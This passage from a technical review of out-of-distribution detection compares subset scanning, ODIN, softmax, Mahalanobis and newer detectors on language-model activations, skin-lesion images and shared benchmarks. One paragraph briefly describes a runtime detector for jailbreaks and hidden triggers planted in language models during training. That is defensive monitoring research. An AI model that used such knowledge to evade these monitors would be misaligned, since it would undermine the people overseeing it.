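The results for stereotyped sentences match the calculation for the skin clinic. When these sentences made up 10% of the inputs, the scan did no better than flagging sentences at random, and at 50% it found almost all of them. For toxic sentences, recall fell as their share increased. Precision rose but stayed at about one and a half times the share, so much of the rise came from the larger proportion of toxic sentences in the inputs.

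With false sentences, the scan's precision rose to 100%, but it found only a quarter of them. When the two-tailed scan was repeated on batches that were half false, the first round found 25% of the false sentences, and the total rose to 51%, 75% and 94% over the next three. The false sentences may therefore form several groups with different patterns, of which a single scan finds only one. The scans may also have found so few because they used Higher Criticism, which tends to select small groups.

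More rounds also produce more false alarms, because a scan always returns the highest-scoring group, even when no anomalies remain. After five rounds on batches with 10% false sentences, the detector had flagged 85% of all sentences. Rateike and colleagues suggest stopping just before the group's score drops. A classifier doesn't need a stopping point, since it classifies each sentence separately.

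A developer who wants to know whether a model represents some kind of content can assemble a batch with a large share of anomalous inputs. The results for batches with 10% anomalous inputs are more relevant to someone who monitors live traffic and can't control that share. Even in an assembled batch, a scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model lacks a representation of that content, as Rateike and colleagues acknowledge.

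### Language-model studies in 2025 and 2026

Group scanning has had few published uses on language models since then. The main one, by Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, uses it to locate known content and not to detect unknown anomalies. They call the method Deep Scan. (DeepScan, a component of the 2026 toolkit DeepSight, is unrelated.)

The study covers 14 personas, such as "politically conservative", "extraverted" and "utilitarian", each with 300 statements that fit the persona and 300 that don't. The statements that don't fit serve as the background set, and the scan looks for a group of statements and nodes in the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3. The selected statements fit the persona with a precision of 0.77 to nearly 1.00 and a recall of 0.76 to nearly 1.00. Telling a persona apart from others on the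 same topic was harder. When the background consisted of statements from the other political personas, precision for the conservative persona fell from 0.84 to 0.47.

Cintas and colleagues were mainly interested in which nodes the scan selected. The five ethical personas shared 719 of the layer's 4,096 nodes, and each had only 15 to 57 that no other ethical persona used. The four political personas shared 386, and each had 84 to 227 that no other political persona used. Cintas and colleagues conclude that the model represents political views in more distinct places than ethical ones. They also report that a classifier given only the selected nodes did as well as one given the whole layer, so the scan kept the information the classifier needed. This result doesn't show that the model uses those nodes when it writes in a persona's voice. Changing the nodes' activations would test this, but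 the paper leaves that to future work.

Detectors meant for live use tend to score each input separately. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, computes a Mahalanobis score across all of a model's layers to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and hidden triggers planted during training. Like subset scanning, the method needs only normal examples, in this case 200. But it can score each prompt on arrival, while a group scan needs a batch.

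## Perturbation and scanning combined in skin-image diagnosis

In 2021, Kim and colleagues built a detector that perturbs a skin photograph and then scans the network's activations. It detected photographs from unfamiliar cameras much better than the softmax score did. It did about as well as guessing on one of two diseases missing from the training data, and worse than guessing on the other.

### One classifier and two tests

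Kim and colleagues fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, on ISIC 2019. This dataset contains 25,331 dermoscopic images (taken through a lit magnifier held close to the skin) covering eight diagnoses. They excluded the two diagnoses with the fewest images, dermatofibroma (a harmless firm lump) and vascular lesion, from the training data and used them as the unknown diseases.

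The pictures from unfamiliar equipment came from SD-198, which has 6,584 pictures of 198 diseases, mostly taken with digital cameras and mobile phones. Kim and colleagues sampled ten sets of 260 pictures and averaged the results. SD-198 includes eczema, acne and other conditions that the classifier wasn't trained on, so many of its pictures combine a semantic shift with a non-semantic one. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar equipment.

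The detector scans six convolutional layers, the pooling layer after them and the softmax layer. It scores each layer separately, and the picture's anomaly score is either one layer's score or the sum of all eight scores.

The background set consisted of the network's training pictures. A network can respond differently to pictures it trained on than to new ones from the same source, so even a normal test picture might get slightly unusual p-values. A developer can correct for this by using normal pictures that the network hasn't seen to set the threshold.

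### A perturbation that makes the softmax score useless

ODIN's users normally choose the temperature and step size at which the softmax score best separates normal from anomalous inputs. For their variant, ODIN-low, Kim and colleagues instead chose a temperature of 2 and a step size of 0.2 because the softmax score did no better than chance at those settings, with an AUROC of 0.5 in both tests.

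ODIN-low's step is 50 times the largest that Liang and colleagues tried, 0.004, if both papers scale pixels in the same way. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it would change every color value by 51 of 255 brightness levels. The detector perturbs the background pictures too, so the scan compares perturbed pictures with other perturbed pictures.

Kim and colleagues point out that the usual ODIN settings are tuned to the softmax score, so they should work best near the end of the network, while ODIN-low isn't tied to the last layer and did better in early ones. This explains why ODIN-low doesn't have to help the last layer, but not why it helps the first, since settings that ruin one layer's score could easily ruin all of them.

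One possible reason is that the step's direction depends on the whole network. Suppose a first-layer node adds up three pixel values with weights of 1, −1 and 1. If the gradient's signs at those pixels are plus, minus and plus, a step of 0.2 raises the node's total by 0.6. If the signs are plus, plus and minus, the total falls by 0.2. The signs come from a gradient that passes back through every later layer, so two pictures that produce similar first-layer activations can get different steps. After the step, the first layer's activations may reflect differences that previously appeared only in deeper layers. Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

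### New cameras and new diseases

The table gives AUROCs. The values shared by the preprint, the workshop version and the version published in 2022 are identical, but the published version omits two of the rows.

| Detector | New cameras (SD-198) | Dermatofibroma | Vascular lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.744 | 0.809 | 0.732 |
| ODIN | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.653 |
| Scan of softmax layer | 0.682 | 0.808 | 0.708 |
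| Scan of pooling layer | 0.627 | 0.374 | 0.579 |
| Scan of first layer | 0.416 | 0.509 | 0.625 |
| Scan of softmax layer, with ODIN | 0.512 | 0.718 | 0.633 |
| Scan of first layer, with ODIN-low | 0.854 | 0.476 | 0.398 |
| Sum of all eight layers, with ODIN-low | 0.910 | 0.476 | 0.404 |

On images from the new cameras, ODIN-low raised the first layer's AUROC from 0.416 to 0.854, and adding the other layers raised it to 0.910. The results varied by less than 0.02 across the ten sets of pictures, so the improvement isn't due to chance. On the unknown diseases, the same detector did much worse than the plain softmax score. Scanning the softmax layer without perturbation roughly matched the softmax score there, but didn't beat it.

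Kim and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, at the threshold that gives the highest value. On the new cameras, it was 0.710 for the softmax score and 0.869 for the combined method. On the diseases, it was 0.765 and 0.705 for the softmax score, and 0.659 and 0.672 for the combined method.

For vascular lesions, the AUROCs of 0.404 and 0.732 show the difference much better than the F1 scores of 0.672 and 0.705, which obscure most of the failure. If half the test pictures are anomalous, a detector that flags every picture has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.667, which is about the same as the combined method's F1 score.

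### Why the combination fails on unknown diseases

According to Kim and colleagues, the perturbation probably blurs the features that distinguish one disease from another, since these pictures come from the same collection as the training data. This explanation seems right but incomplete. Only the softmax layer in the table detected the diseases well, and ODIN-low uses the settings that make the softmax score uninformative.

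Summing the scores across layers makes the problem worse. At DenseNet-121's usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, the first convolutional layer has 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 nodes, while the softmax layer has seven. A normal input's scan score grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, so the softmax layer hardly affects the total. Consistent with this, the sum of all eight layers had almost the same AUROC on the diseases as the first layer alone. On SD-198, the sum did clearly better than the first layer, so some of the other large layers must have helped.

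The first layer's activations give little sign of a new disease when the images come from familiar equipment. Its nodes respond to small patches of color and texture, which depend heavily on the camera and lighting. Vascular lesions may be a partial exception because they are often red or purple, which could be why the unperturbed first layer reached 0.625 on them.

Blurring can lower an AUROC to 0.5, but not below it. With about 250 vascular lesions and a similar number of normal pictures, the standard error is about 0.025, so the AUROC of 0.404 for vascular lesions is a real reversal, while the 0.476 for dermatofibroma could be chance. The one-sided p-values might have caused the reversal, as in the autoencoder and speech experiments.

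For a clinic, the main difficulty is that the best setup depends on the kind of anomaly, which nobody knows in advance. The preprint describes perturbing the pictures to detect new equipment and scanning them unperturbed to detect new diseases. A clinic could run the combined method alongside the softmax score and treat a photograph as suspicious if either one flags it. To keep false alarms at 5% or less, it could allow each detector a 2.5% false-alarm rate, which would make both somewhat less sensitive.

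### How fair the comparison was

The ODIN baseline didn't perturb the images in the camera test. Kim and colleagues tuned ODIN for each test on the other test's anomalies, and tuning on the unknown diseases gave a temperature of 10 and a step size of zero. ODIN's result of 0.745 in the camera test therefore comes from temperature scaling alone, and the test doesn't compare ODIN's usual small step with ODIN-low's large one. In the disease test, ODIN's step was only 0.0002.

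A step of zero also means that the softmax-layer scan "with ODIN" processed unchanged SD-198 pictures. Its AUROC still fell from 0.682 to 0.512, so the temperature alone caused the drop. A different temperature can change how pictures rank at each node, and the p-values depend on that ranking.

Tuning ODIN on one kind of anomaly and testing it on another is good practice, but Kim and colleagues didn't do this for ODIN-low. They chose its settings by the softmax score's AUROC on both kinds of anomaly, which requires pictures already labeled as anomalous, yet they describe the method as needing no prior knowledge of OOD samples. This may have given ODIN-low only a small advantage, because they chose the settings to make the softmax score fail rather than to make the scan succeed. But a developer without anomalous pictures couldn't follow the procedure as written. By contrast, Huang and colleagues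 built a detector from perturbations in an orthogonal subspace and chose its settings using only normal pictures, including when they tested it on skin diseases.

Two missing experiments make it hard to say what caused the improvement on SD-198. One is a control with random noise. If random signs with a step of 0.2 raised the first layer's AUROC as much as the gradient's signs did, the link to ODIN would be irrelevant. The other is a sum of all eight layers without ODIN-low, which is needed to measure the perturbation's effect on the best result.

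The comparison also lacks a density baseline, such as the Mahalanobis distance, although Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested one on the same type of network.

The published version omits ODIN's settings, so its readers can't tell that the step was zero. It still gives ODIN-low's settings and explains how they were chosen. Its main claim is a little weaker than the preprint's. The preprint's introduction says that the approach outperformed the softmax score and ODIN on new equipment and was competitive on new diseases, while the published introduction says "comparably or better" for both. For new diseases, only the scan of the softmax layer without perturbation did comparably or better.

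There are also minor inconsistencies, none of which would change the main results. The network has seven outputs, although removing two of eight diagnoses leaves six. The text gives 253 dermatofibromas and 225 vascular lesions, while the skin-tone groups in the preprint add up to 233 and 252.

### Results by skin tone

Most pictures in public skin datasets show light skin, so a detector might treat dark skin as an anomaly in itself. To check, Kim and colleagues estimated skin tone from the healthy skin in each picture. They used the individual typology angle, which depends on the average luminance $L$ and yellowness $b$ of those pixels:

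$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L-50}{b}\right) \times \frac{180°}{\pi}$$

Skin with an angle above 41° counts as light, skin with an angle of 28° or less counts as dark, and anything between counts as intermediate. Healthy skin with a luminance of 70 and a yellowness of 15 has an angle of 53° and counts as light. If poor lighting lowered the luminance to 57 without changing the yellowness, the angle would be 25° and the same skin would count as dark. The groups may therefore partly reflect lighting, which varies a lot in SD-198.

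Kim and colleagues then computed AUROCs separately for the anomalous pictures in each group:

| Test and skin tone | Pictures | Softmax | ODIN | Scan of softmax layer | All layers, ODIN-low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatofibroma, light | 171 | 0.810 | 0.716 | 0.786 | 0.451 |
| Dermatofibroma, intermediate | 52 | 0.807 | 0.699 | 0.870 | 0.518 |
| Dermatofibroma, dark | 10 | 0.749 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.562 |
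| Vascular lesion, light | 185 | 0.721 | 0.640 | 0.707 | 0.384 |
| Vascular lesion, intermediate | 58 | 0.758 | 0.649 | 0.713 | 0.400 |
| Vascular lesion, dark | 9 | 0.770 | 0.894 | 0.695 | 0.787 |
| New cameras, light | 986 | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.683 | 0.893 |
| New cameras, intermediate | 1,278 | 0.737 | 0.738 | 0.680 | 0.920 |
| New cameras, dark | 326 | 0.732 | 0.721 | 0.686 | 0.923 |

According to the preprint, detectors tend to do better on dark skin. Its evidence is that the dark group had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 comparisons (six detectors on three sets of pictures), but ten of those 13 come from the two disease tests, which had only ten and nine pictures of dark skin. With nine pictures, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUROC by 0.11.

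The largest gap was for vascular lesions, where the combined method had an AUROC of 0.787 on dark skin and 0.384 on light skin. This gap is harder to dismiss than the others because it is about four standard errors. But that calculation assumes the nine pictures are independent, and several could come from the same patient or clinic. The result is a good reason to collect more pictures, but it is too little evidence for a general claim.

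On SD-198, with 326 pictures of dark skin, the pattern is weak and depends on the detector. The softmax score and ODIN did slightly worse on dark skin than on light skin, and the combined method did slightly better. In the three comparisons where dark skin came first, it led the next group by at most 0.005.

A higher AUROC for dark skin wouldn't necessarily benefit these patients. If dark skin itself raises the anomaly score, the detector will flag more of their unknown diseases, but also more of their ordinary moles. The table can't show whether this happens because it splits only the anomalous pictures by skin tone. Measuring it would require splitting the normal pictures too and comparing the false alarms. The published version replaces the table with a graph, which shows that performance on dark skin varied more between layers, but its introduction still says that detectors do better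 on darker skin.

### Other detectors on skin pictures

Pacheco, Sastry and colleagues (2020) had already provided the missing density baseline in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms With Deep Neural Skin Cancer Classifiers*. They adapted a method based on Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features in a layer respond together. The detector stores the lowest and highest value of each matrix entry for each class, and measures how far a new picture's values fall outside that range. Unlike Kim and colleagues' scan, it responds to unusually low values as well as high ones. It also divides each layer's deviation by the deviation expected for that layer before adding the results, so a large layer doesn't automatically dominate.

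Pacheco and colleagues tested the adapted method on DenseNet-121 networks trained on ISIC 2019. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal pictures, it rejected 83.1% of a set of clinical skin photographs, while the Mahalanobis distance rejected 68.6%. Kim and colleagues don't report a rejection rate at this threshold, but if their normal and anomalous scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.910 would correspond to rejecting about 60%. The two studies used different photographs, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that the combined method is better than either of the others at detecting new equipment.

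Unknown diseases were harder for these detectors too. The test data for the ISIC 2019 competition included a class of conditions absent from training. Across four network designs, the Mahalanobis distance detected that class with AUROCs of 0.523 to 0.561, and the adapted Gram method with AUROCs of 0.693 to 0.702. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2021) cites a finding by Bagchi and colleagues that detecting new classes lowered the average accuracy across classes on the same test data.

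A developer can avoid tuning on real anomalies by making artificial ones. In *Out of distribution detection for skin and malaria images*, Zaid, Ali and colleagues (2021) locate the part of a picture that matters most to the classifier and cover it with healthy skin from elsewhere in the same picture. They then train the last few layers to separate these altered pictures from the normal ones, so the method isn't post-hoc. But similar pictures could have been used to choose ODIN-low's settings without real anomalies.

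More recent results on unknown skin conditions are still modest. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the full method reached an AUROC of 0.733 on one skin dataset and 0.857 on another. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal pictures, it also accepted 74% of the anomalous pictures in the first dataset and 56% in the second. Its AUROC on a third dataset, NCT-CRC, was 0.910.

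Pictures from new cameras aren't always easy to detect either. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, tested 13 networks with ISIC pictures as the normal data and smartphone pictures of skin lesions as the anomalies. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.40, and nearest-neighbor distances and most of the other scores did about as badly. The smartphone pictures were typically closer to the training data than new ISIC pictures were. Yet a simple classifier that used the same features, and was trained on labeled examples from both sources, could tell the two kinds of picture apart with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.81.

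This is an extreme case, because the networks' training had deliberately made the two sources hard to distinguish. Hospitals may want such training so that a diagnosis doesn't depend on the camera, but a detector based on the same features may then fail to flag images from a new camera.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 40 detectors, including ODIN, the softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance but not subset scanning. They trained their main classifiers to separate malignant from benign lesions in ISIC pictures without ink marks or color charts, and used pictures containing these objects as anomalies. Most detectors did better when the object's color was similar to a lesion's. AUROC was on average 7.1 percentage points lower for dissimilar colors than for similar ones with detectors that use hidden layers,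 and 1.5 points lower with those that rely on the output or the layer just before it.

The ink results are based on only 22 pictures with red ink. The color charts provide better evidence, because there were hundreds of them and the effect remained when Anthony and colleagues digitally recolored them. The effect matters in practice because purple ink, one of the dissimilar colors, lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

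Their explanation is that color already varies a lot among normal pictures, and many detectors give less weight to directions in which normal pictures vary. Subset scanning probably shares this weakness. If a node's normal activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an activation 2 above the average has a p-value of about 0.02. If the standard deviation is 4, the same activation has a p-value of about 0.31 and contributes little to the score.

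Detection also depended on the choice of layer. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* shows that in some layers the Mahalanobis distance detected red ink no better than purple or black ink. For each kind of object, the study reports the settings with the highest AUROC on that object, so a clinic choosing a layer in advance should expect a lower AUROC.

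## Comparison with the baselines on shared benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers on detecting anomalous inputs and found no consistent choice of test data, so results from different papers are rarely comparable. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, tests about 40 methods on the same images and, for post-hoc detectors, the same networks. It doesn't include subset scanning, but it does include ODIN, which on average does no better than the softmax score it was designed to improve.

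### How OpenOOD v1.5 works

The benchmark has four sets of normal images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) and ImageNet-200 (200 of those classes). For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network. For each of the other sets, they trained a smaller ResNet-18 three times and averaged the results.

| Normal pictures | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Anomalies for tuning |
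|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, places | 1,000 TinyImageNet pictures |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, places | 1,000 TinyImageNet pictures |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 OpenImage-O pictures |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 pictures from 980 other classes of the full ImageNet collection, and NINCO contains 5,879 hand-selected pictures. Zhang and colleagues removed pictures that overlapped with the CIFAR classes, including 1,203 from TinyImageNet. They also left out the shrunken TinyImageNet and LSUN pictures from ODIN's original tests, because obvious resizing artifacts make them trivial to detect.

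The software chooses the settings that give each detector the highest AUROC on normal validation pictures and the anomalies in the last column. A developer therefore needs some anomalous pictures, but they don't have to be the same kinds as those in the test.

### ODIN and the baselines

The table gives AUROCs, with near-OOD before far-OOD. "Temperature only" divides the logits by a temperature but leaves the picture unchanged.

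| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.880, 0.907 | 0.803, 0.778 | 0.833, 0.901 | 0.760, 0.852 |
| Temperature only | 0.881, 0.910 | 0.809, 0.787 | 0.837, 0.908 | 0.771, 0.876 |
| ODIN | 0.829, 0.880 | 0.799, 0.793 | 0.803, 0.917 | 0.748, 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842, 0.897 | 0.587, 0.694 | 0.619, 0.747 | 0.554, 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.906, 0.930 | 0.802, 0.824 | 0.816, 0.932 | 0.711, 0.902 |

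ODIN outperformed the softmax score on far-OOD data in three of the four benchmarks but did worse on near-OOD data in all four. On ImageNet-1K, it was 0.042 ahead on far-OOD data and 0.013 behind on near-OOD data. On CIFAR-10, where earlier results had established ODIN's reputation, it did worse on both.

Temperature scaling alone improved on the softmax score in all eight comparisons. ODIN, which adds an input perturbation that requires computing a gradient, did worse than temperature scaling alone in five of them. The two detectors may use different temperatures, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the perturbation.

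The energy score, which needs only one pass through the network, is also a strong competitor. On ImageNet-1K it matched ODIN's 0.895 on far-OOD data and did slightly better on near-OOD data, at 0.759. It was also ahead at a fixed threshold, according to figures in the work of Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*. To catch 95% of far-OOD pictures, ODIN had to flag 44.0% of normal ones and the energy score 38.4%. (Yang and colleagues define this rate the other way round, but the figures match OpenOOD's, where anomalous inputs are the positive class.)

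The Mahalanobis distance came last on every benchmark except CIFAR-10, and on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K it was barely better than chance. This is a weakness of the original version more than of distances in general. A later version reached 0.770 on the same data by subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together, much as a likelihood ratio cancels the background. Nearest neighbor was the best of the five detectors on far-OOD data on every benchmark, but it also fell behind the softmax score on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K.

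Rankings can also change with the network, and the choice of network can matter more than the choice of detector. When Park and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-1K test with other network designs, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.664 on a DenseNet and 0.883 on a RegNet, where it matched the softmax score.

In all these figures, only new classes count as anomalous. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the trained classes also counted as normal. On ImageNet-1K, the softmax score's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-OOD data and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far-OOD data. Most detectors lost more than 10 percentage points on near-OOD data.

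### Results from 2025 and 2026

Park and colleagues found that the loss curves more sharply for anomalous inputs, and they proposed a detector called FOLD based on this finding. FOLD measures the curvature with respect to the features just before the logits, which takes much less computation than using all the weights. It first divides the feature vector $h$ by $\|h\|^\alpha$, a power of its length, which acts like a temperature that varies with the input.

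| Detector | Average AUROC over the four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.844 |
| ODIN | 0.841 |
| Temperature only | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.862 |
| FOLD | 0.872 |
| FOLD with clipped activations | 0.879 |
| FOLD, α chosen from normal data | 0.862 |

After ten years of research, the gain over the softmax score is about 0.035. FOLD's lead over nearest neighbor disappears when $\alpha$ is chosen without anomalies, although nearest neighbor was itself tuned with anomalous validation images. Much of the benefit may come from the rescaling. On CIFAR-10, dividing the features by their full length raised the softmax score's AUROC from 0.898 to 0.920. On ImageNet-200, the same rescaling helped the softmax score slightly but reduced the energy score's AUROC from 0.875 to 0.649.

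The largest recent improvement comes from using other test inputs. OODD keeps a running store of the feature vectors that have looked most anomalous so far and lowers the normality score of any new input that resembles them. On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues report a far-OOD AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.824 for nearest neighbor. On near-OOD data, AUROC rose only from 0.802 to 0.821.

OODD, like group scanning, relies on anomalies often resembling one another. Benchmarks suit this approach because they contain thousands of anomalies from a few datasets. A clinic that sees one unknown disease a month would probably benefit much less.

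Retraining the network hasn't solved near-OOD detection either. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) mixes the features of different classes to create artificial anomalies, then trains the network to give them shorter feature vectors than it gives normal pictures. On near-OOD data, it reached 0.924 for CIFAR-10, 0.831 for CIFAR-100 and 0.842 for ImageNet-200. The ImageNet-200 result is less than 0.01 above that of the plain softmax score in OpenOOD. The best way to score inputs with the retrained network also varied between datasets. Feature length gave the 0.924 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.431 on CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing.

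The trade-off between detecting near and far anomalies persisted in November 2026. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for a softmax score based on class centroids (the average feature vector of each class). The score made large gains on far-OOD data, especially textures, but consistently did worse on SSB-hard. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, its AUROC on SSB-hard was 0.692, compared with 0.721 for the ordinary softmax score.

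OpenOOD's numbers seem reliable. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compared new implementations of six baselines with OpenOOD's published results for the ResNet-50. Four agreed to within 0.02 percentage points on near-OOD data. Differences on far-OOD data were larger, up to 1.3 points, and the paper attributes them to the composition of the test sets.

### New classes and new forms in DomainNet

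OpenOOD's far-OOD images usually differ from the training data in both class and visual style, so ODIN's advantage there could come from detecting either difference. Hsu and colleagues separated the two using DomainNet, which has photographs, sketches, infographics and quick drawings of the same 345 classes. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 classes and left the other 172 classes out of training.

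None of the detectors used anomalies for tuning. This was the untuned version of ODIN, and the Mahalanobis detector gave every layer equal weight.

| Anomalous pictures | Shift | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | Semantic | 0.751 | 0.699 | 0.536 |
| Sketches, trained classes | Non-semantic | 0.755 | 0.807 | 0.595 |
| Sketches, new classes | Both | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.604 |
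| Infographics, trained classes | Non-semantic | 0.796 | 0.827 | 0.815 |
| Infographics, new classes | Both | 0.821 | 0.853 | 0.809 |
| Quick drawings, trained classes | Non-semantic | 0.788 | 0.964 | 0.674 |
| Quick drawings, new classes | Both | 0.805 | 0.969 | 0.661 |

ODIN detected quick drawings of familiar objects almost perfectly but was worse than the softmax score at detecting new objects in ordinary photographs. For the same new classes, changing from photographs to another form raised ODIN's AUROC by 0.15 to 0.27 but the softmax score's by only 0.05 to 0.07. On quick drawings, ODIN's AUROC was only 0.005 higher for new classes than for familiar ones.

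This suggests that ODIN mainly measures how strongly the network responds to a picture's visual form, and depends little on whether the class is familiar. A photograph of an unknown animal still has fur, shadows and foliage that the network has learned to respond to. A quick drawing is a few lines on a blank background, so its logits are probably closer together and change less as the pixels change. Both effects lower ODIN's score.

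Hsu and colleagues didn't measure the gradients on DomainNet or test temperature scaling without the perturbation step, so this explanation is still a guess. But it fits ODIN's losses on near-OOD data in OpenOOD and its poor results on unknown skin diseases.

None of the three detectors would be much use in practice for detecting new classes. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal photographs, softmax and ODIN each rejected about 15% of photographs of new classes, and Mahalanobis rejected 5%, no more than guessing would. ODIN also rejected 79.9% of quick drawings of classes the network was trained on, and softmax rejected 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues would count these rejections as false alarms.

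The Mahalanobis distance detected random noise with AUROCs above 0.99, but otherwise beat the softmax score only on infographics of trained classes. The same untuned version had reached 0.980 when separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, compared with 0.881 for the softmax score. Its success on small images therefore didn't carry over to larger and more varied ones.

### A trained class labeled as anomalous

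A low score on near-OOD data can also come from a mistake in the test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran investigated a perturbation detector that had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents. Memos were the supposedly anomalous class, but they were also in the network's training data and the detector's set of normal examples. The detector was therefore marked wrong for correctly treating memos as familiar.

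The detector perturbs the network rather than the document. It runs a transformer on the document once normally and 25 more times with different attention heads switched off. (An attention head is a component that combines information from different parts of the input.) It then summarizes the responses in 77 numbers, such as how far the feature vector moved and how close it stayed to each class center. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance of these 77 numbers from those of normal inputs.

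Balachandran removed memos from the training data, retrained the network and repeated the test. The table also shows some of the other tests and a classifier trained on labeled normal and anomalous examples. The classifier measures whether the 77 numbers contain the information needed to tell the two apart, though it isn't a fair comparison for the tests.

| Anomalous inputs | Perturbation | Mahalanobis on features | Nearest neighbor | Classifier with labels |
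|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memos, with the leak | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Memos, corrected | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |
| Résumés | 0.888 | 0.880 | 0.883 | 0.992 |
| Scientific documents | 0.818 | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.959 |
| Newsgroup posts (trained on film reviews) | 0.868 | 0.927 | 0.924 | 0.994 |
| Posts about Mac hardware (trained on other newsgroups) | 0.595 | 0.514 | 0.571 | 0.882 |
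| House numbers (trained on CIFAR-10) | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

Correcting the leak brought the perturbation detector up from below chance but didn't make it competitive. It lost to the plain Mahalanobis distance in 10 of the 12 corrected tests in the paper's main table, even though it needs 26 passes through the network instead of one. One of its two wins was by 0.008, and the other was on the Mac posts, which every detector handled badly.

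Of the 77 numbers, those describing how far the features moved under perturbation were also the least useful. On newsgroup posts, they reached only 0.658 by themselves, compared with 0.868 for the full set. Distances to class centers and changes in feature length accounted for most of the difference, and a detector can measure similar properties without perturbing anything.

An earlier detector of this kind assumes that anomalous inputs move further than normal ones when heads are switched off. On the newsgroup posts, its average AUROC was 0.192, and below 0.5 for all five trained networks, because the anomalous posts moved less than the normal text. ODIN's assumption that normal inputs respond more strongly would have fit these results better, although ODIN measures a different response.

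The audit shows why a perturbation detector needs to be compared with a plain distance on the same features. It doesn't test ODIN's gradient step, so it can't show that input perturbation is useless. The labeled classifier's high AUROCs suggest that the responses contain enough information to detect anomalies, but normal examples alone don't show which changes in those responses indicate an anomaly.

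Balachandran then looked for the same leak in 24 standard pairs of image datasets, flagging a pair when a supervised classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 but the better of the two unsupervised detectors stayed below 0.65. In a controlled trial, this rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean tests. Among the standard pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-10 images scored by a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. Because this pair involves no leak, Balachandran attributes the flag to the similarity of the two datasets.

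The leak therefore doesn't explain ODIN's near-OOD results on the CIFAR benchmarks. The audit didn't cover ImageNet, where some older test sets have a different fault. According to a 2023 study by Bitterwolf and colleagues, more than half the pictures in some supposedly anomalous collections contain objects from the training classes. They created NINCO to avoid this problem.

### Subset scanning has no benchmark result

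OpenOOD v1.5 does not list subset scanning among its methods. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not include it in the 22 methods they compared in March 2026 using results from papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard, and Park and colleagues' comparison also omits it. By September 2026, researchers could test detectors on several shared benchmarks at once. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) uses a single procedure for OpenOOD, ICONIC-444 and the medical collection OpenMIBOOD.

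Subset scanning's absence from OpenOOD isn't evidence that it would do badly there. Zhang and colleagues gave priority to methods that had public code and came from leading conferences and journals, and most scanning studies looked for adversarial noise or synthetic images, which OpenOOD doesn't include. Those studies show that scanning can find a signal in some layers, and that searching for a subset of nodes can beat scoring all the nodes together. But they didn't test nearest neighbor or the energy score on the same inputs, so their results can't be used to rank scanning against either one.

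The closest thing to a shared test is the skin study by Kim and colleagues, in which scanning with a large perturbation was better than softmax and ODIN at detecting images from new cameras but worse at detecting new diseases. This resembles ODIN's pattern on DomainNet, but the study's one network and two unknown diseases are too few to predict a result on ImageNet.

The Gram-matrix detector's results show the risk of extrapolating from separate studies. An adapted version did better than the Mahalanobis distance on skin pictures, but in OpenOOD the original version scored only 0.587 on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, against 0.842 for Mahalanobis. Using many layers didn't help the Mahalanobis distance there either, as its multi-layer version scored 0.604 on the same data. Scanning also draws on hidden layers, so adding more of them may not help.

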